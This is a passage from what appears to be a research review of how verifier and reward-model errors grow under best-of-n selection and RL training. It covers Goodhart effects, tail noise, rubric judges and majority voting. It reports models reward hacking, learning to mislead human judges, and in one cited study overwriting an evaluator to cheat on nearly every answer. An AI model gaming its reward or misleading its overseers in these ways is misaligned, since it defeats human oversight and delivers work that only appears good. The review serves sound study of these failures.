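The timing of cheating is even harder to predict from a test of the verifier on a fixed set of answers. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that coding models that cheated more before training did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of answers per task all changed the timing. A simulator fitted to ten training runs of a small model predicted the typical timing for a larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. But the simulator needs training runs in the same environment, with the same loopholes, and a test on fixed answers cannot replace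 those runs.

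## How often the highest-scoring outputs are wrong

As n grows, the one answer that best-of-n returns comes from a smaller and smaller fraction of answers at the top of the verifier's score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that with 64 draws the winner comes from the top 1% of the generator's answers about half the time. A static test on 1,000 ordinary answers contains only about ten from that top 1%, so the verdicts on them barely affect the measured accuracy. The test therefore predicts the result of selection well only if the verifier's errors at the top of its range resemble its errors elsewhere.

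### Bell-shaped noise

In the simplest model, a score is the answer's true quality plus random noise. Suppose quality and noise are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The verifier then ranks a random pair of answers correctly 75% of the time. Because quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, an answer's expected quality is half its score.

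| Answers drawn (n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Quality of the best answer drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Half of the apparent gain is noise at every n, which is the regressional effect again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Quality still rises as n increases. If the best 30% of answers count as correct, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is wrong only about 5% of the time, compared with 70% for a random answer.

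The same verifier is much worse at ordering its own top answers. Two random answers differ in score by 1.6 on average, but the top two of 100 differ by only about 0.5. The expected difference in quality between those two is half their score difference, while the uncertainty about each one's quality is the same as for any other answer. The higher-scoring one is therefore better only about 60% of the time. This happens because the top answers are closer together, not because the verifier is less reliable on them, so a drop in pairwise accuracy does not by itself show that selection will fail.

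*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop for a language-model judge that graded answers against written rubrics. The judge's scores matched GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the lower figure partly reflects rubrics too coarse to separate two good answers.

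Their theory explains why such errors matter in training too. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1 is about 22,000 times the multiplier for one that scores 0. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly soon came close to the ideal result, but one that reversed the order of the best answers eventually ruined the policy.

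### Heavy-tailed noise

The outcome changes if very large errors are more common. For example, the quality could stay as before while the noise follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has much thicker tails. Noise above 10 would then occur in roughly one in a thousand answers, whereas with bell-shaped noise it would practically never occur.

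An answer can score 10 with 5 points each from quality and noise, or with average quality and 10 points of noise. If the noise is bell-shaped, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely, because one huge deviation is far rarer than two moderate ones. If the noise follows the t-distribution, average quality with 10 points of noise is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split.

An answer that scores 3 now has an average quality of about 1.0. The average falls to 0.7 at a score of 6, 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. The top score is usually around 10 among 1,000 answers and around 100 among a million. The average quality of the top-scoring answer therefore rises at first as n grows, then falls back towards 0, the average for a random answer. Selection eventually stops helping, though it doesn't make the result worse than random if the noise is independent.

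Gui and colleagues work out the intermediate cases for answers whose quality has an upper limit. With bell-shaped noise, the quality of the answer that best-of-n selects approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace noise, whose tails shrink exponentially, quality levels off between the average and the limit. With heavy-tailed noise, it eventually returns to the average. In their simulations of t-distributed noise with up to 512 draws, quality began to fall in every case with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

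Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. They model optimization as discarding every answer that scores below a threshold and then raising the threshold. Average quality returns to where it started under four conditions:

- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is independent of quality.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.
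- As t grows, the chance of quality above t shrinks faster than the chance of an error above t, by more than a factor of t.

If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows indefinitely, again assuming independence.

### Why a KL penalty does not help

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward is trustworthy. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the reward itself is heavy-tailed, and their proof does not require independent errors. For any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

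Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy gives a share 10/t of its output to answers with rewards above t and otherwise behaves as before, which raises the average reward by about 10 or more. For t = 1,000, those answers make up 1% of the output and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, they make up 0.001% of the output and the divergence is 0.0003 nats, so both the KL penalty and the effect on the quality of a typical answer are close to zero. If the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the same shift would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large t was.

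The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training would still have to find them. In the example with t = 1,000, training would have to discover answers that the original model produces once in a billion tries. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together, in which case quality might grow too.

Best-of-n sampling cannot exploit a heavy tail in the reward with so little divergence from the base model, because its divergence depends only on n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones, the selected output's reward grows no faster than a power of ln n.

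Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts by Llama-7B-chat looked roughly normal. On strings of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-reward strings found only very improbable ones. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

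Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, so this is some evidence against the catastrophic case. But it comes from only two models, and 16,000 texts are too few to show what happens once in a billion answers.

### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell as they optimized against small reward models. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality could not cause this fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

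Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Answers of quality between −1 and 1 get noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get none. An extreme score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre answer with a lucky error, because answers of extreme quality are rarer still. They say the average quality of these high-scoring answers approaches 0 as the score increases. The correct limit is 1, the quality of the best noisy answers, but with either limit, average quality stops growing as scores rise.

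Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. If a verifier's noise is normally distributed but its spread depends on answer quality, then as n grows, the highest scores eventually all come from answers at the quality level with the largest spread. If the verifier is noisiest on bad answers, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where quality eventually fell, the verifier still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. The verifier with bell-shaped noise orders only 75% of pairs correctly, yet its results keep improving as n grows.

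*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Its analysis assumes independent errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and studies two cases.

In the first, quality and error are both normal and may be correlated, and quality varies more than the error does. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high threshold m,

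average quality of answers scoring above m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67m for independent errors, 0.62m if c is 0.3 and 0.78m if c is −0.3. Quality keeps rising in all three cases, but the correlation between score and quality among the answers above the threshold shrinks towards zero, much as pairwise accuracy fell among the top answers in the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. In a normal model, average quality follows the same straight line at every score, so a static test of ordinary answers also applies to the top ones.

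In the second case, quality is never negative and averages 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst answers. Raising the threshold drives the average quality of the answers above it to zero, the lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that this average falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what happens with independent errors.

That contrast disappears when answers are compared by rank instead of score. In the example, the top 1% of answers have an average quality of about 0.01 whatever the shape of the tail, because changing the shape changes the size of the large errors but not their order.

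### The slope of the ROC curve

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would select the same answer if heavy-tailed scores were compressed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. How often the selected answer is correct depends on how likely an answer is to be correct at each rank. When every answer is either correct or wrong, the ROC curve contains this information.

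For a single question, let T(F) be the verifier's true positive rate at the threshold where its false positive rate is F. The strictest thresholds lie at the left end of this curve, so the slope at the origin, T′(0), describes the highest scores. If the slope is 20, the strictest thresholds accept 20 times as large a share of the correct answers as of the wrong ones.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this slope and the generator's accuracy p determine how often the selected answer is correct as the number of draws grows without limit:

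limiting accuracy = T′(0) × p / (T′(0) × p + 1 − p)

The limit is the same for best-of-n and for rejection sampling with an ever stricter threshold. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, the limit is 90% with a slope of 20, 30% with a slope of 1, and 4% with a slope of 0.1. With a slope of 1, then, the extra draws don't improve accuracy. These figures come from the earlier formula for precision, taken at the strictest possible threshold. The formula assumes that the curve is smooth near the origin and that no group of correct answers outscores every wrong one. If such a group exists, the limit is 100%.

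This analysis also applies to the noise models if answers above a quality threshold count as correct. The slope at the origin is infinite with bell-shaped noise, so the limit is 100%, whereas the slope is 1 with heavy-tailed, independent noise.

For small n, accuracy depends on the whole curve. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the curve. An ordinary test of pairwise accuracy on a question measures A, so it predicts best-of-2 accuracy on that question exactly. As n grows, accuracy depends increasingly on the part of the curve next to the origin.

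Dorner and colleagues also prove that best-of-n never gets worse with more draws if the curve is concave. A concave curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, so a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct.

### Why a small trial cannot predict a large one

Suppose two verifiers, C and D, score a generator's answers to a question, and 30% of the answers are correct. Both verifiers give middling scores to 35% of the answers, of which 80% are correct, and low scores to nearly all the rest, which are mostly wrong. They differ only in the top-scoring 0.1% of answers, which are all correct under C and all wrong under D. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, both verifiers rank the correct one higher 92% of the time.

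| Answers drawn (n) | Correct with verifier C | Correct with verifier D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 79% | 78% |
| 100 | 82% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 29% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A developer who tried ten draws would find the two almost indistinguishable. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For rejection sampling, a trial with a limited number of draws reveals the ROC curve everywhere except in a stretch next to the origin, which describes the answers that stricter thresholds would accept. The trial therefore can't show whether accuracy would fall to zero as the threshold tightens, because the verifier ranks the wrong answers in that stretch first, or rise to 100%, because it ranks the correct ones first.

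The same argument works approximately for best-of-n, because rearranging a thin enough slice of the top-scoring answers changes the results at small n by an arbitrarily small amount. Knowing that the curve is concave would rule out a decline, but accuracy could still stall soon after the trial or keep rising to 100%.

These proofs show that verifiers like D are possible, but not that they are common. They also assume that the developer has only the trial's results. A developer with 10,000 labelled answers to a question could check the ten that score highest. Even so, Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of labelled answers can guarantee the result when n is larger than the pool.

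Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and judges. The judges reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of a handful of questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, then estimated the judges' ROC curves and predicted the results of selection. The predictions were accurate, but the curves came from the same samples, so the test confirms the formulas without showing that a developer could forecast new results. On one question, several judges gave nearly identical results up to three draws but diverged with more.

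They also ran both selection methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 tests, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge gave the same accuracy when the generator drew few answers, but clearly different accuracy when it drew more. A developer who had tested only with few answers might have chosen the smaller judge to save money.

The result may extend to training. Dorner and colleagues prove that for accept-or-reject rewards, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the rejection-sampling distribution as the penalty shrinks to zero. However, training may not find that policy in practice.

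### Accept-or-reject verdicts

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives all accepted answers the same score, so a developer can only pick among them at random. Iyengar proves that the formula given earlier for rejection sampling also holds here, with precision as the ceiling. In the proof, the draws arrive in random order, so picking an accepted answer at random is the same as taking the first accepted one, as rejection sampling does.

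If the verifier ranks answers, the ceiling becomes its precision among the highest-scoring ones, which can be higher or lower than its overall precision. Iyengar found both outcomes with one scoring method that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on n, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA's science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

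A verifier with a low average error rate can still limit accuracy to a low level on hard questions. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of verifier errors on 512 GSM8K questions with 32 answers each. A perfect verifier chose a correct answer 77.2% of the time. Reversing 10% of its verdicts at random lowered this to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%. That is not far above the 21.1% from reversing half the verdicts, which makes them uninformative.

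The loss is large because, for many questions, few of the generated answers are correct. If one answer in 32 is correct and the verifier misjudges 10% of both correct and wrong answers, it will accept an average of 0.9 correct answers and 3.1 wrong ones out of every 32.

Answers accepted after more attempts are also more often wrong, as Stroebl and colleagues found with unit tests. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues had three mathematicians recheck 300 answers by Qwen3-8B that an answer-matching rule had accepted, without telling them how many attempts each question had needed. The mathematicians judged 28% of the answers wrong on questions where the rule had accepted an answer within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight.

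These rates are far higher than the rates reported earlier for answer-matching rules, probably because the mathematicians also judged the reasoning. Rao and colleagues describe accepted answers that reached the right number without a valid derivation. Many of them would count as correct if only the final number mattered.

### Errors that several judges share

Asking more judges is a good way to raise the ceiling if their errors are independent, but Iyengar found that they often are not. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If every judge had accepted each wrong answer independently at the average rate of 50.7%, the figure would have been about 15%.

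Taking a majority vote makes the verdict that judges usually give on an answer even more likely. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the precision ceiling on a question if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Going from one call to a majority of nine lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 problems, although the average ceiling hardly moved, from 71.8% to 71.7%. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by a majority of judges, the same change raised the average ceiling from 56.9% to 63.8%.

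One judge's accuracy on a fixed sample would not distinguish these cases. Which case applies depends on whether the judge's errors are spread thinly over many wrong answers or concentrated on a few that nearly always pass. Repeated calls help remove the scattered errors but reinforce the concentrated ones.

### How often selection fails in practice

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter model to score solutions and kept the top-scored one. Accuracy improved with up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. If the decline was real, Dorner and colleagues' theorem implies that the verifier's ROC curve was not concave on at least some problems, meaning that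 some high scores were weaker evidence of a correct solution than lower ones. Cobbe and colleagues generally used 100 solutions per problem, which captured most of the benefit.

The broadest evidence on later reward models suggests that such failures are uncommon at small n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving programming, the four top-scored answers were correct less often than the average answer. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the losses were between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

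Gui and colleagues found that ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good as a measure based on the top answers at identifying cases in which limiting n would help. Ranking accuracy had an area under the ROC curve of 0.972, compared with 0.983 for the other measure, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against the strongest form of the pessimistic view, at least for n up to 32, because ranking accuracy did predict which reward models were unsafe to select with.

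The spread of the top scores, used without any labels, did worse than chance, at 0.355. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the scores' upper tail to decide how strongly to select on each question. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, but their result suggests caution about it, because the shape of the scores does not show which high-scoring answers are wrong.

Real scores don't necessarily have the normal tails that the simplest model assumes. Iyengar forecast how often the top-scored software patch would be correct. The forecast was 5 points too high when it used the observed upper tail of the scores, and 7 points too low when it used a normal tail instead.

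Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on MATH-500 and GSM8K with 256 answers per problem. None showed a statistically reliable decline when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answer, losing 6 percentage points on MATH-500 as the number of answers rose from 4 to 256. Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline only beyond 400 solutions, more than any of these tests used.

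## How verifier error changes during training

Best-of-n draws every answer from one fixed generator, so a developer can test the verifier on the same distribution of answers, but training changes that distribution at every step. The optimists' calculation, in which average reward is FPR + J × c for a share c of correct answers, holds during training only if the verifier's true and false positive rates stay the same. Each percentage-point rise in c then adds J points of reward, and since J is never more than 1, reward cannot rise faster than c. So if reward rises by more than the share of correct answers during a training run, at least one of the verifier's error rates has changed.

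### Extrapolation beyond the tested answers

The extremal effect is one reason error rates change. Developers fit a reward model to examples, which give little indication of how it will score answers unlike them. Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length. An answer of x hundred words has quality 4x − x², so quality rises up to 200 words and then falls. A developer fits a straight line to graded answers of 50 to 150 words and gets a score of about 2x + 0.92.

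| Length in words | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| 150 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| 200 | 4.92 | 4.00 |
| 300 | 6.92 | 3.00 |
| 400 | 8.92 | 0.00 |

Between 50 and 150 words, the line explains 98% of the variation in quality and ranks every pair of answers correctly. A static test on ordinary answers would measure its pairwise accuracy as 100%, however many answers it included. A policy trained on this score will write longer and longer answers. Quality improves at first and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Given two answers of different lengths between 200 and 400 words, the line always gives the worse one a higher score.

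This example has no noise, so lucky errors did not cause the failure. A better fit would not reliably prevent it either. A curve fitted to the marked answers could match their quality exactly, and in this example it would also be right about longer answers. But if quality had levelled off at 200 words instead of falling, the marked answers would have been the same, and the same curve would have been wrong about longer ones.

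Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same process in language models. Strong optimization moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. In robotics, Wan and colleagues note that how much is lost by replacing human judgement with a learned verifier depends on how much the data it later judges differs from its training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from mathematical training in which the developers did not update a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, and it became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on.

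### Judges that apply a rubric

A rubric lists separate criteria for a good answer, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a judge considers met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with such rewards. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training.

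Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
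| Wrong acceptances before training, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of new credits that were wrong during training | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak medical judge, the wrong share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points when the policy had 14 billion or 32 billion parameters. Each setting had only one training run.

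A judge with constant error rates could also produce this rise, so the rise alone doesn't show that the judge's error rate is growing. Suppose that at every checkpoint the judge wrongly credits 40 criteria that it did not credit before, and stops wrongly crediting 40 others. Suppose also that it credits every criterion the policy has newly learned to meet. If there are 60 of these at the first checkpoint, 40 of the 100 new credits are wrong, or 40%. If there are only 20 at a later checkpoint, 40 of the 60 new credits are wrong, or 67%, although the judge is no worse.

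The rewards are better evidence that the weak judge's error rates changed. The reward from the weak judge rose sharply, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts improved much less and then levelled off. Constant error rates cannot produce that pattern. The panel's reward may miss some real improvement because it requires all three members to agree, but it closely tracked the reward from the strong judge. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also support this interpretation. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the score of the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

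The weak judge made mistakes more often as training went on, but the mix of mistakes barely changed. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer didn't say, or accepted a related idea or the right general topic as enough. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one gave about seven times as many wrong credits.

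In the fitted-line example, training reached answers unlike any in the test. Here the policy seems instead to have produced more of the kinds of answers that the judge already got wrong. A developer who recorded the kinds of error in a static test might therefore have predicted which ones to expect, but not how many. But the groups are broad and could include new ways of fooling the judge.

The strong judge's steady record also depends on treating the rubric as the definition of a good answer. When panel members compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalized false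 or irrelevant material. For a developer who wanted good medical advice, many of the strong judge's acceptances were therefore also errors, and these errors probably became more common during training.

### Majority votes

Some training methods use neither reference answers nor judges. In majority voting, the policy writes several answers to a question, and the most common one becomes the reference. Suppose two of eight answers give the same wrong number, and each of the other six gives a different wrong number. The vote accepts two of the eight wrong answers, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 25%. Training then makes the accepted answer more common. Once all eight answers match it, the FPR is 100%.

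*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. It tracked reward accuracy, the share of answers for which the majority vote gave the same reward as the true reference would have. At first the policy did as well as one trained on the true references. Later, reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

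High reward accuracy at the start of training can be misleading. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers were scattered and rarely matched a wrong majority, so they rightly went unrewarded. He et al. prove that if the majority answer to each question never changes, training converges on a policy that always gives it. Reward accuracy in the study Gupta and Joshi cite would then fall from 92% to 37%, because every answer would be rewarded but only 37% would be correct.

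The policy would also end up right 37% of the time. That would often be an improvement, because the majority answer tends to be right more often than a single answer. The proof therefore explains why the verifier gets worse but not why the policy does. The policy can fall below its starting accuracy only if some correct majority answers become wrong.

When He and colleagues trained a policy for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, it remained stable, but with 512 or more it consistently collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to parameters that affect the answers to every problem. For example, a general preference for one value can gain reward from all the problems at once, while a change that affects only one problem can gain reward only from that problem. In the extreme, the policy gives the same answer to every problem. In the paper's experiments, removing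 this shared influence prevented collapse, and restoring it made the policy collapse again.

A verifier can also become very inaccurate without ruining the policy. He et al. selected 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet the policy's scores on two mathematics competitions improved. The policy was a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so the majority votes may have contributed little to the improvement.

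A verifier's error rate can also rise and then fall again. In another experiment, He and colleagues had a model solve number puzzles and check its own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. They interpret the drop as a failed attempt to exploit the verifier. The recovery could also mean that the model got better at checking.

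Majority voting is an extreme case because the policy's own answers determine the reference answer. These runs show that a verifier's error rates can change quickly, but they are weak evidence about a judge that stays fixed during training.

### Human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward imitates people's judgements. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and those judging programs could run their own tests.

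| Task | Training reward | Human FPR before training | Human FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions and programs that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase. Training barely improved correctness, so it is also unlikely that the model's mistakes became subtler because it was more capable. Wen and colleagues also trained control models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and the human false positive rate rose much less.

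The judges' comments suggest why they missed the mistakes. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, some passed all three to five tests, and the code was harder to read. The models had never trained on these judges' verdicts, so what they learned from the automatic rewards seems to have carried over to human judges.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment, repeated it, and found no evidence for the original claims. According to a reader's comment on a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen defends the setup as realistic.

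Chandna and colleagues object to the evidence that ordinary RLHF led models to mislead people in these experiments, though they do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to do so. The false positive figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. They may still show what happens to human judges when a policy has learned to exploit a badly designed reward, because the judges did make those mistakes.

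### Verifiers with a reference answer or tests

For verifiers that compare answers with a trusted reference, nobody has directly measured the growth of exploitable false positives during training, as Gupta and Joshi acknowledge. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Some results are consistent with constant error rates. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the reward from xVerify-3B stayed close to the gold reward, and in Zhang's, false positives did not become a larger share of the rewarded programs. That share can stay constant while the false positive rate rises, because a policy that improves writes fewer wrong programs, but Zhang's policies improved by only a few points, so the rise would be small.

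Other results do not fit. The reward from Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier rose while the gold reward fell. Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted test results without running the tests, and its reward kept rising after the score on the real tests stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi also describe logic puzzles in which the policy was supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule predicted. The policy learned to list the labels instead, and the reward began to diverge from true performance at about step 250.

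The logic checker was an ordinary program that always gave the same answer the same verdict, so the change must have come from the answers. He and colleagues are more confident in external checks, writing that "a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves". The checking procedure does stay the same, but its error rate can still change. The same HumanEval tests accepted a much larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of a weak model's, even though neither model had trained against them.

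A gap between reward and correctness does not show which of the verifier's error rates has changed. Suppose a policy is right 50% of the time and its verifier has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, so the average reward is 0.325. If the policy learns to write its answers in the form the verifier expects, the TPR might rise to 90%. The average reward would then be 0.458 even if the share of correct answers had fallen to 48% and the FPR had stayed at 5%.

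To separate these cases, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Training a second policy on true correctness, as Wen and colleagues did, would help show how much of any rise in the FPR comes from the policy's greater ability rather than its exploitation of the verifier.

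## Whether the optimizer finds the errors that exist

A verifier's false positives do no harm in training until the policy produces an answer that triggers one. For example, one of Huang and colleagues' verifiers accepted some kinds of worthless answers that the policy trained against it never exploited. The damage a flawed verifier does therefore depends partly on how well training searches for its flaws.

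### Discovery by sampling

Training can reinforce an error only if the policy happens to sample it. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial policy that has 16 fixed actions for each prompt. If none of the actions shows a trait, training can't make that trait more common, even if the trait would come with high reward. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, so in practice the number of answers sampled during the run limits which errors turn up. As with best-of-n, an error that occurs in a fraction f of answers has a probability of 1 − (1 − f)^N of appearing at least once in N answers.

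The table applies this to an error that appears once in 100,000 answers, assuming that nothing changes its frequency before it first appears.

| Sample | Answers (N) | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A static test | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| A 100-step run by Soubki and colleagues | 12,800 | 0.13 | 12% |
| A 500-step run by Egashira and colleagues | 128,000 | 1.3 | 72% |
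| The first 450 steps of a run by Huang and colleagues | 3.7 million | 37 | over 99.99% |

A run needs about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of meeting the error.

For the policy to learn a wrongly accepted answer, the answer must appear in a sample and receive a higher reward than its group's average. In a group of eight, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if the verifier rejects the other seven, +0.38 if it rejects only one, and zero if it accepts them all. Policies therefore learn wrongly accepted answers mainly on questions that they usually fail. On a question that the policy otherwise answers correctly, a false positive receives no more reward than the right answer.

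The error must then recur often enough for the gains to accumulate. Huang and colleagues' policy generated 8,192 answers per step, so an error with a frequency of one in 100,000 would appear about once every 12 steps. If each appearance made the error 10% more common, the waits between appearances would shorten, and the error would become common after about 130 steps. If each appearance added only 1%, this would take about 1,200 steps, which is longer than most of the runs described so far.

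Training on all the other answers can also make the error rarer. If the error becomes 1% rarer per step, it loses about 11% of its frequency between appearances, slightly more than the 10% it gains from each one, so it fades. An error that started twice as common would lose only 6% between appearances and would spread. These rates are invented, but they show how a small difference in starting frequency, or a chance early appearance, can decide whether an error spreads.

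Luck seems to matter in real runs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy was trained on mathematics problems against a language-model judge, with ten random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, and the habit became entrenched within about 170 steps. If half of all runs collapse, a single trial run has an even chance of making the verifier look safe. An early failure to exploit a verifier doesn't show that it is safe either. In another study they cite, a policy that could overwrite its evaluator tried to cheat, failed, backed off, and later succeeded. By the end, one model cheated in 99.9% of its answers and solved 1.2% of the problems.

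### When training found planted errors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a model takes to discover a known flaw in its reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with a two-part reward. One language-model judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a certain superficial feature, such as particular words. They did eight runs, testing four features on each of two task sets, one on following instructions and one on health questions.

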